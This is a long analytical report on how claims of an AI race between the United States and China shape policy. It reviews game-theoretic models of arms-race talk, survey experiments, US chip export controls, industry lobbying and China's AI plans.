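In this pattern a hostile speech is not always bad news. Baliga and Sjöström cite Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks. Their example of a dangerous government posing as friendly is Hitler's, which agreed in 1935 to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's without intending to comply. Sorting leaders into these types is much harder before the outcome is known than after.

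Talk can prevent a race in this model, but it may not, because there is always another outcome in which both governments ignore what they hear. The result also requires the gain from arming alone to be small, whereas leaders who claim that AI will bring a decisive advantage are saying it is large. If leaders persuaded both governments in the example that being ahead was worth 60 instead of 1, sixty governments in a hundred would arm whatever their rival said or did, and friendly messages would be of little use. This strengthens the case for Jervis's advice to play down the gains from arming alone. Baliga and Sjöström warn that their model cannot settle whether the spiral view or the deterrence view is right, because they assume that distrust is the problem.

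*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) reaches a related conclusion from a model of crises in which a threatened state can build arms, look for allies or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. In the model, an adversary's statements can change beliefs about its intentions even though making them carries no direct penalty. Because sounding hostile can lead the other state to arm, seek allies or attack, a government has some reason not to do so lightly.

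### Provocation by a third party

Claims about a rival often come from people who do not decide whether to arm, such as company executives, columnists and generals. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) adds such a person, called an "extremist", to their model. The extremist knows how willing government A is to arm, but government B does not. The extremist can only send a public message, and everyone knows what the extremist wants.

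A hawkish extremist, or provocateur, can make arming more likely when each government is more inclined to arm if the other does. Suppose the cost of arming again runs evenly from 0 to 100, being ahead is worth 20, and being unarmed against an armed rival means a loss of 60. Governments with costs above 60 never arm. Without a provocateur, each government arms if its cost is below about 33, and the chance that both do is 11 per cent.

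The provocateur speaks up only when A's cost is between about 34 and 44, where A would otherwise hold back but can be frightened into arming. B understands this and arms unless its cost is above 60. A expects that and arms too. Overall, the chance that both arm rises to 18 per cent. Part of the increase comes when the provocateur stays quiet, because B then concludes that A is not one of those that would have held back. Both governments would be better off without the provocateur, even if A is very willing to arm. A pacifist in the same position has no effect, because everyone knows that a pacifist would always send the calming message.

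The results change if the advantage of arming against an unarmed rival outweighs the harm of being unarmed against an armed one. A government that expects its rival to arm is then more likely to back down. In this case a provocateur has no influence, but a peace campaign in A does. It reveals that A can be deterred, so B becomes more aggressive and A backs down.

Provocation can also lower the chance of conflict. If the governments are unsure which of these two situations they are in, a provocation may lead one of them to back off. Adding a second provocateur, in B, may make peace more likely, because A can take that provocateur's silence as a reassuring sign about B. But if B's leader would look weak by not responding, the hostile outcome can become the only possible one, and the two governments cannot agree to ignore the provocation.

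Americans who warn that China is racing to AGI resemble the provocateur in some ways. An executive with access to the White House may well know better than Beijing how far the president can be pushed. But the provocateur's message works only because the rival hears it, and Altman's 2017 warning to intelligence officials was private. Wang's newspaper advertisement fits better because it was public, although there is no sign that Beijing took it as a clue to Trump's intentions.

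### Models of an AI race

An AI developer can get ahead by neglecting safety, so a race carries the danger that the winner loses control of what it has built, as well as the danger that a rival wins. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), before governments talked about an AI race. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.8, there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

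If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the most capable team cuts its safety just enough to keep the second-best from overtaking it. Its safety level then equals its capability lead divided by enmity, again capped at 1. The table shows the risk of disaster in four cases, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

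| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know nothing choose a moderate or high level of safety, but a team that sees a rival close behind cuts corners on safety. The last row is a partial exception. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, though knowing nothing is still safest.

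A warning that a rival is catching up should therefore have the same effect as the rival actually catching up. With enmity at 1, a leader that believes it is 0.8 ahead keeps its safety at 0.8. If a warning convinces it that its lead is only 0.2, it cuts safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 per cent.

This is consistent with the history of the missile gap, when better information calmed the Americans down in 1961 because the truth was reassuring. In the model too, a team that learns it is far ahead can be fully safe and still win, but teams will often learn that the race is close.

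*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts, for the sake of argument, two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about survival. It argues that under those assumptions racing is a mistake, for three reasons. A rival that expects to become defenceless has a reason to attack before the project is finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower's army would be fatal to its maker. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a handful of people enormous power at home, which could end American democracy.

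They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, in which each state will hold back if it believes the other will. In their illustration, a state scores 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Holding back is then the better choice if a state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The conclusion depends heavily on the score for racing alone. If that score were 9, the chance would have to be more than one in two, and if it were above 10, racing would be the better choice even if the rival were certain to hold back.

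Advocates of racing will object that American control of superintelligence would be worth far more than the game's payoff of 2. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which racing makes sense. If Washington thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not, a state that cares only about its own survival will race. The disagreement is therefore about how likely China is to build superintelligence and how dangerous it is to build, neither of which can be worked out from the game. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that reassuring speeches are enough. They consider a public promise a weak commitment and think nothing a government can realistically promise would outweigh a threat to its survival, so they rely on each side being able to check what the other does.

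Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for two self-interested states to agree to stop. Each state either pauses or races. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing improves a state's odds of winning. When one of two equal states races and the other pauses, the one that races wins 82 per cent of the time, if there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. The cost of catastrophe is measured against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1, and can exceed it. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the lowest cost at which a state would pause when its rival is equal.

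| Assumptions | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two figures in each row, both states will pause if they trust each other and race if they do not. Below the lower figure, they race whatever they say. Leaders who talk of dominance are making the same claim as the table's "winner takes all" assumption. If they convince both governments, a pause requires about twice as much fear of catastrophe as when the loser can expect 30 per cent of the benefit. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier, so confident predictions that it is coming soon would also make one harder.

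Boasting about a lead may not help either. If one state has a lead of 0.2 and the other assumptions in the first row are unchanged, the leader will pause, whatever its rival does, when the cost of catastrophe is above about 1.4. The state that is behind will race against a pausing leader unless the cost is above about 3.6. Contrary to the deterrence view, it does not give up, because the risk of catastrophe is the only downside to racing in this model. A model that included spending on chips, electricity and engineers would give the state that is behind a financial reason not to race.

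Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are getting closer to being met, because experts, the public and governments have become more worried since 2023. They admit that the scope for a pause still looks small. Their evidence includes the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt and the international declaration signed at Bletchley Park that year. This evidence is more about the fear of catastrophe than the supposed prize for winning.

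### Experiments on race talk

Researchers can use models to work out what follows if people believe a claim, but they need experiments to find out whether hearing it changes people's minds. Zhang and Dafoe ran such an experiment in June 2018, in a survey of 2,000 American adults by the polling firm YouGov, and reported it in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They randomly divided respondents into four groups and told all of them that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning.

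One group read nothing more. Another read a short news article in which a senior national security official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. A third read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The last group read a similar warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then rated how much they agreed that the United States should spend more on military AI, even at the risk of worsening the race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* reports the answers, weighted to match the population.

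| Message | People | Agree with more military AI spending | Agree with cooperating with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Stay ahead of China | 505 | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| Risks of an arms race | 493 | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 51.2% |

The message about staying ahead did not increase support for military spending. Only the warning about the risks of a race had a detectable effect, and it slightly reduced support. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* puts the reduction at 27 per cent, but that figure cannot refer to the share of people who agreed, which fell by only three points. The share who opposed the spending changed more, rising from 14 to 20 per cent. Most people did not see military spending and cooperation as alternatives, and their answers on the two were almost unrelated.

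The experiment is weak evidence that race talk is harmless. Every group had already heard that a race was beginning, so there was no comparison group without race talk. A single short article is also less exposure than years of speeches, and the survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT made AI a widely discussed subject.

Opinion polls since then show what Americans think but not whether leaders' claims shaped those views. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people, 72 per cent of whom rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND concludes that the worry comes from attitudes to China in general. In June 2026, 54 per cent of Republicans told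 Pew Research Center (2026) that being the leader in AI was important, against 34 per cent of Democrats. This gap matches what the two parties' leaders have been saying, but Republicans might have held the view before their leaders voiced it.

The answer also depends on whether a question mentions the downsides of winning. Most American voters in Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result.

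*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, about six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and human control. The survey did not test the effect of talk about an arms race. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who thought AI was riskier were more likely to support its military use. Fear of AI may therefore not reliably lead to support for restraint, though a correlation cannot show which opinion came first.

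None of these studies tested officials. Secret briefings, budgets to defend and a duty to plan for the worst case shaped what Slade, Beria and McNamara did, but Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had none of these. The spiral view also depends on how officials in one capital react to speeches made in another, which a survey of American voters cannot measure.

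## American claims about AI dominance and the decisions that followed

When Zhang and Dafoe surveyed voters in 2018, officials in Washington were already treating AI as a contest with China. Over the next eight years American leaders claimed that AI would decide which country dominated the world, that America was ahead, and that China was about to overtake it. They also made decisions that only a government can make, chiefly to limit chip sales to China. Companies supplied most of the money for AI and would probably have spent most of it even if leaders had made no speeches.

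### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

American alarm about Chinese AI began in July 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American companies soon cited it. The journalist Yi-Ling Lu recalls in Transformer that the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS paid for a piece in *The Atlantic* that called the AI contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators, after a scandal over users' data, that rules on uses such as facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead. A year later Defense Secretary Mark Esper pointed to China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

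Congress had by then set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Its 15 members included senior people from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The commission's *Final Report* warned in March 2021 that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to pass the United States within a decade if trends did not change. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) put the American lead at a few years.

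The commissioners wanted the US government to double non-military spending on AI research every year, to $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and to work with allies to control exports of chipmaking machines. According to Lu, they also called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending.

The Pentagon's request for AI funds only a little more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion. In July 2022 Congress approved a larger sum, about $52 billion, for American chipmaking and related research, but members had introduced an early version of that bill in 2020, before the commission reported.

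On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking at a conference run by a group that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Three weeks later the government blocked sales of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China.

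The speech cannot have caused the controls, which officials must have been drafting for months. The controls are more closely linked to the commission. Lu cites a *WIRED* investigation that traced them to a few people who had moved between a Georgetown University research centre, CSET, and the White House. One was Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission and earlier studied risks to human survival at Oxford. The controls came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so public excitement about chatbots did not prompt them.

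### The belief in a decisive lead

After ChatGPT, three ideas spread among Biden's advisers: that AGI was only a few years away, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Anyone who believes all three has reason to put a lead of a few months ahead of almost any other concern. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a January 2025 Axios article based on private conversations with Biden's aides. The aides worried about misinformation and lost jobs, but they had calculated "every move, every risk" to keep China from getting there first. In his farewell address that month, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes, Biden asked for safeguards and said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI.

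The departing officials' last decisions were consistent with the single-minded focus on China they described to Axios, though officials leaving office have a reason to describe themselves that way. In January 2025 they announced caps on chip sales to most of the world, partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries.

In November 2024, the *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, recommended first a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). It proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the Defense Secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. All 12 commissioners approved the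 report.

The commissioners offered little evidence that China was trying to build AGI. One of them, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Their report runs to almost 800 pages but mentions AGI only where it recommends that America pursue it.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time. He said it should not rely on the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought. The alarms of 1909 and 1957 rested on poor estimates, whereas Kuiken wanted to act without waiting for an estimate. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week".

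No Manhattan Project for AGI followed. The closest equivalent was probably the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 to apply the Energy Department's supercomputers and data to scientific research. He compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

### Two ideas of winning

On 23 July 2025 Trump told an audience that America had started the AI race and was going to win it, Axios reported. In the Action Plan he called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in a White House (2025) release. The plan's introduction, annotated in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), likened the contest to the space race, a comparison Schmidt's commission had rejected four years earlier.

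These officials defined winning differently from Biden's advisers. Under the plan, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" wins because it will set the world's standards. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", a package of chips, data centres, models and software. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares economic victory to securing oil and military victory to building nuclear weapons.

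The difference matters most for chips. If winning means reaching AGI first, every advanced chip China buys helps it get there. But if winning means selling American technology everywhere, withholding chips loses American companies sales and encourages China to make its own. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Policy has moved between these two positions, both of which can be described as beating China.

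| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden's administration blocks sales to China of top AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | It adds the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | It announces caps on sales to most other countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Trump's administration requires a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China | Tighter |
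| May 2025 | It drops the caps on other countries | Looser |
| August 2025 | It allows H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the stronger H200 for a 25 per cent share | Looser |

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that US export controls raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China, and that the H20 rule left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. Chinese developers adapted by building models that need less computing power. A 2025 analysis in Phenomenal World judges that the Biden-era limits were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it, and attributes the later loosening partly to American firms that wanted customers abroad. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider*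 (2025) notes that dropping the caps would help Nvidia as well as buyers in India, Singapore and Malaysia.

Congress has been more consistent than the administration about denying China advanced chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told a 2026 hearing that America must keep "a decisive lead", according to the think tank AEI. As of June 2026, the administration still strictly controlled sales of advanced chips to China but had not imposed a blanket ban.

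When the Action Plan came out, Trey Herr, who runs a cybersecurity programme at the Atlantic Council, wrote that without knowing where the race is going "it will be hard to say when we've won".

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

The claims became blunter in 2026. In an AI strategy issued in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than using systems that did not fully do what people intended.

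In May Trump put off signing an executive order on AI because it might hurt America's position against China. He told reporters that he would do nothing to "get in the way of that lead", according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article republished by Senator Jim Banks' office. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order that asked, but did not require, companies to share advanced models with the government before release. Trump publicly gave the race as his reason for the delay, which is better evidence of its influence than timing alone. The delay was short, though, and any larger effect would depend on how much the administration weakened the order, which outsiders cannot see.

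On 23 June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead. He said that China was willing to discuss AI only because America was in front, "so we have to stay ahead". Reagan's supporters similarly argued that missile defence had brought the Soviets back to arms talks in 1985. Bessent's claim is easier to believe because he was describing recent talks that he was handling himself. But he was also defending his own policy, and China might have agreed to talk out of its own concern about AI.

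On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the AI industry should slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. When reporters asked Trump about it the next day at his golf resort in Ireland, he said there could be "guardrails", blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", and said he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues quote the phrase in capitals, as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 29 September Trump told a White House audience he did not believe there would be a second place, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

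Trump did not say what the winner would gain. A Chinese official could take him to mean sales, military supremacy or both, and a cautious official would plan for the worst. Trump's remark about second place also matches the "winner takes all" assumption in Roussel and colleagues' model, the one that makes a pause hardest to agree on.

### What the government did and what companies would have done anyway

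Governments paid for the battleships, bombers and missiles of earlier arms races, but American companies are paying for most of this one. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, about seven times the Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024, and American firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

The Pentagon's share has grown. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, but that total includes drones and other unmanned vehicles, so it is not comparable with the earlier figures. The Pentagon sent the request to Congress in June 2025, a month before the Action Plan.

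The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The first would exist without the second, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta want the same customers and engineers, and investors would back them even if China had no AI industry. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, before any of the major federal decisions.

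The chip controls are the clearest case of a public decision that followed from claims about AI dominance, because only a government could have imposed them and no company would have given up the Chinese market on its own.

Deregulation is harder to attribute to claims about AI dominance. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones, the same day. Sacks later said that R1 proved Trump right to rescind the order. But Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, so R1 cannot have been his reason, though competition with China gave him a better justification afterwards.

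On the day the White House released the Action Plan, Trump signed orders to speed up federal permits for data centres and to promote exports of American AI, according to the *AI Action Plan* site. A third order, against "woke AI" in government, had no obvious connection with China. Faster permits probably affected where and when companies built more than whether they built. The plan also covered obstacles that companies cannot remove themselves. The White House summary says American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has expanded its grid, and calls for more power generation and a stronger grid.

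The speeches may have affected what Washington chose not to do more than what it did. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. At a 2025 Senate hearing, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and the Republican Ted Cruz spoke in similar terms. At the same hearing, Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". Companies would have lobbied against strict rules anyway, but legislators in both parties could cite the race as a respectable reason to agree with them.

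### How far behind China is

By 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models was small. In July 2025 Axios reported that most technology experts thought the American lead was shrinking and was at most a couple of years, perhaps only months. The next summer the policy analyst Bill Drexel (2026) wrote in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that Chinese laboratories tended to trail American ones by just months, at a fraction of the cost. These estimates are judgements, and Axios noted that nobody had a good way to tell which of two models was smarter.

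America's production of AI chips is much larger than China's. David Feith, a former national security official, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would produce computing capacity equal to about 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. Huawei, China's main producer, would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, about 1 to 2 per cent as much. The comparison leaves out chips that China buys, rents abroad or smuggles, and in 2026 American prosecutors brought a smuggling case involving $2.5 billion of them. But Chinese companies still complain of a shortage. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the House China committee that Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency because they lack both computing power and capital.

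A speaker can choose the measure that suits the argument, as Balfour and McKenna could with battleships. The gap between American and Chinese models suggests that China is about to catch up, while chip output suggests that America is far ahead. Neither measure shows how much each country uses AI in factories or weapons.

In a September 2026 advisory, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), offered an explanation for the small gap between American and Chinese models. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models by distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. The method is common and often legitimate. The agencies allege that the six firms used middlemen known as "transfer stations" to evade American companies' ban on Chinese users, and took billions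 of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. They believe the Chinese government "likely" knew.

The agencies also assert that distillation is the core of these firms' strategy and not a supplement to it, but they publish no measurements to support this. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. This mistake does not disprove the copying, and the agencies may be relying on secret evidence or on the American companies' own records. They credit distillation with much shorter development times and lower training costs. The efficiency work that Chan described to Congress is another possible reason the gap is small.

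If the agencies are right, Chinese firms that depend on copying American models will stay close behind them but cannot pass them by copying alone, which weakens the warning that China is about to overtake. A decisive American advantage would also be harder to achieve, because rivals would soon use each new American model to train their own. Soviet physicists similarly benefited from the atomic bomb secrets that Klaus Fuchs passed to them. The agencies' remedies include sharing information about suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers those accounts receive.

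### Who tells the story and who gains from it

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies and their allies have used the race with China. Lu's *Transformer* article, which draws on it, describes two groups with nearly opposite aims.

The first group expects AGI soon and wants to keep chips from China. It includes Schmidt, Anthropic, and the researchers at CSET and RAND who influenced the Biden administration. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes, funded both CSET and RAND and paid for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The second group wants fewer rules and more exports. It includes Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several of Trump's advisers. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science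 adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

Members of both groups stand to gain. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while looser controls give Nvidia customers. Palantir, whose chief executive says that either America or its adversaries will own AI, has won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion. In its advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules on training data. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign that told Californians a state bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". A political fund started by the firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI has since raised more than $100 million.

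He and Heeks reviewed academic and policy writing on an "AI cold war" and found that critics make similar complaints about technology firms and defence contractors. They also found critics who argue that the cold war story exaggerates Chinese abilities and reinforces itself by making each country more militaristic.

A claim can be true even if it benefits the person making it. The Vickers manager who walked out on the ice in Danzig in 1909 had an interest in British naval orders, but he did see a battleship under construction. Lu accepts that some advocates are sincere, and discloses that *Transformer*'s main funder is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. That makes the article's criticism of the foundation's network more credible. Anthropic and Nvidia have also spent years lobbying against each other over chips, and this division between the two groups counts against a single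 industry plot.

The research is better evidence of how the idea of AI dominance spread than of whether it changed policy. The best-documented link between the idea and policy is the chip controls. In that case, the people who brought the idea into government came mostly from research institutes, not from companies that would profit. Trump's appointees had commercial ties, but he had his own reasons to favour industry.

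### The case for racing, and the replies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI systems to become able to do AI research themselves. Many copies working at once could then compress years of progress into months, so a country with even a slight lead at that point would soon have weapons that its rivals could not counter. He predicts that the Chinese government will eventually "[wake] up to AGI" and try to steal or build it. He therefore argues that America should guard its laboratories like military secrets, build the computing power at home, and keep a large enough lead that it can slow down when the work becomes dangerous. Aschenbrenner has money at stake, because he started an investment fund based on this forecast that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

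In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies. They would develop AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals and use AI to gain military superiority. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing and moved towards democracy.

Other advocates' arguments do not depend on AGI arriving suddenly. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues that even a six-day lead matters, because having a new model first would let America find and repair holes in its computer systems before China could attack through them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues against relying on agreements, saying that China has habitually taken the benefits of trade deals and used its power to avoid their enforcement.

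Recent evidence supports part of Aschenbrenner's prediction, as AI systems now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. If that work depends mainly on computing power, America's huge advantage in chips could turn a small lead in models into a large one. Nobody can rule this out, and it would leave Beijing in a poor position.

So far, the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Schmidt's commission thought in 2021 that America led by a few years, and by 2026 the lead was down to months. These estimates are rough, but they show no sign of a runaway lead. Drexel works at the conservative Hudson Institute and wants American companies to stop helping China's AI industry, but he calls an advantage large enough for lasting dominance unlikely on either side, because Chinese laboratories follow so closely. He also notes that the atomic monopoly lasted only four years,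 and that American and Soviet leaders still found reasons to sign agreements while they competed.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin accepts that the competition is real but thinks that describing it as a race to a single finish line is incomplete, and that a strategy based on this description could do more harm than the threat itself. Rendall and colleagues add that at most one country can win such a race, and it may not be the United States.

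Mast's argument applies equally to China. If America alone can find security holes for six days, it could also use that time to attack, and officials in Beijing have no way to know that it would only fix the holes. This security dilemma gives both countries a reason to hurry. Amodei's offer asks the rival to accept inferiority first and trust that the benefits will follow, the same weakness that caused the Baruch Plan to fail.

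The advocates' best reply is that a lead leaves room for caution, since a country two years ahead can stop for six months and still be in front. Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 tested whether Washington would use its lead that way. Trump answered that America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. He had given the same reason in May for delaying an order that asked companies only for voluntary cooperation.

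## How China and Russia have responded

China's government called AI a strategic technology eight years before the Trump administration announced a race for global dominance. Chinese policy has become more urgent since then, but most of the change followed American chip controls rather than speeches. Russia's president has made one of the boldest claims of any leader about AI, but his government has spent comparatively little on it.

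### What China's plans contain

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan calls AI "a strategic technology that will lead in the future" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017), seeks a first-mover advantage in it, and sets goals for three dates.

| Date | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
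| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

At 2017 exchange rates, 1 trillion yuan was about $150 billion.

The drafters gave foreign competition as one reason for the plan. They wrote that developed countries were bringing out AI strategies to seize the initiative and that China had to do the same. The Obama administration had published a research strategy for AI the previous October. But China had already issued an AI plan in May 2016, which CSET has translated as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that China's big technology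 companies had put a great deal of money and time into AI well before the government set targets.

Much of the 2017 plan concerns domestic problems, including an ageing population, health care and what the drafters called social stability. The drafters also acknowledged that China trailed in fields including high-end chips, core algorithms and basic theory.

Xi Jinping used similar language in October 2018, when he told the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and that developing it would help China win the initiative in global competition. In another Politburo address on AI in April 2025, he called for self-reliance in chips and basic software and for AI with practical uses, and warned of unprecedented risks. This was two and a half years after the United States imposed chip controls and three months before Trump's Action Plan.

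In August 2025 the government issued detailed guidelines for "AI Plus", its programme for using AI across the economy. The State Council (2025) wanted smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It named six fields, including scientific research, industry, public services and international cooperation. The premier had announced AI Plus in March 2024, so the programme did not begin as a reply to the Action Plan, although the guidelines came out a month after it. AI Plus was modelled on Internet Plus, a 2015 programme that did the same for the internet. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the guidelines matched how the party had thought about AI six years earlier, as a tool for its economic and social goals.

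China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, adopted in March 2026, has a more competitive tone. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. He quotes military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and finds the language strikingly similar to that of the American Action Plan.

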